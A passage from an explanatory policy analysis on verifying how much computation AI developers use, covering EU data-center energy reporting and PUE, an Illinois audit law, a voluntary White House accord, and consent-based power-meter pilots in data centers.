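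Europe's energy rules cover data center buildings but not what they compute. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment must report their energy performance, and TechTarget reports that the Commission is preparing a rating scheme and a minimum standard. One of the main figures is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. An inspector could use PUE to estimate how much of a site's power goes to computing, but the operator supplies both power figures. If a 100 MW site reports a PUE of 1.25 when the true figure is 1.20, it understates the power of its computing equipment by about 3.3 MW, enough for roughly 3,300 accelerators and their servers. A rating scheme would give operators a reason to report a lower PUE instead, which would raise the estimate of their computing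 power. The survey that the US Energy Information Administration proposed in November would also collect operators' own figures.

In the United States, Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. Auditors allowed to examine a company's records could ask for telemetry if their mandate covers how much computation a run used. Installing a meter on a power supply is more intrusive and would probably need an express provision.

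The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might look at telemetry when checking those controls, but none of the three involves an inspectorate's meter.

| Rule | Telemetry | Independent meter |
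|---|---|---|
| EU evaluations of general-purpose models | Probably, on the machines that host the model | Not mentioned |
| EU information requests to model providers | Possibly, as documents | No |
| EU on-site inspections | Possibly, as records seen during a visit | No right to leave one in place |
| EU data-center energy reporting | No; site figures only | No; operators report their own figures |
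| Illinois audit law | Depends on the auditor's mandate | Unlikely without an express provision |
| White House accord | Only through a company's own auditor | No |

Gargiulo and Kulp expect a probe like theirs to need its own regulation. Until then, the practical route is consent. The owner of a data center can let an inspectorate install a meter, and a company that rents out space or chips could make metering a condition of the lease. Baker and colleagues suggest pilot programs built on voluntary commitments by companies or on work with government AI safety institutes. A pilot on the main panels of one hall would need about a dozen meters and would reveal very little about any model. The contract should require notice before the operator removes a meter. Otherwise, the operator could end the arrangement the day before starting an undeclared run.
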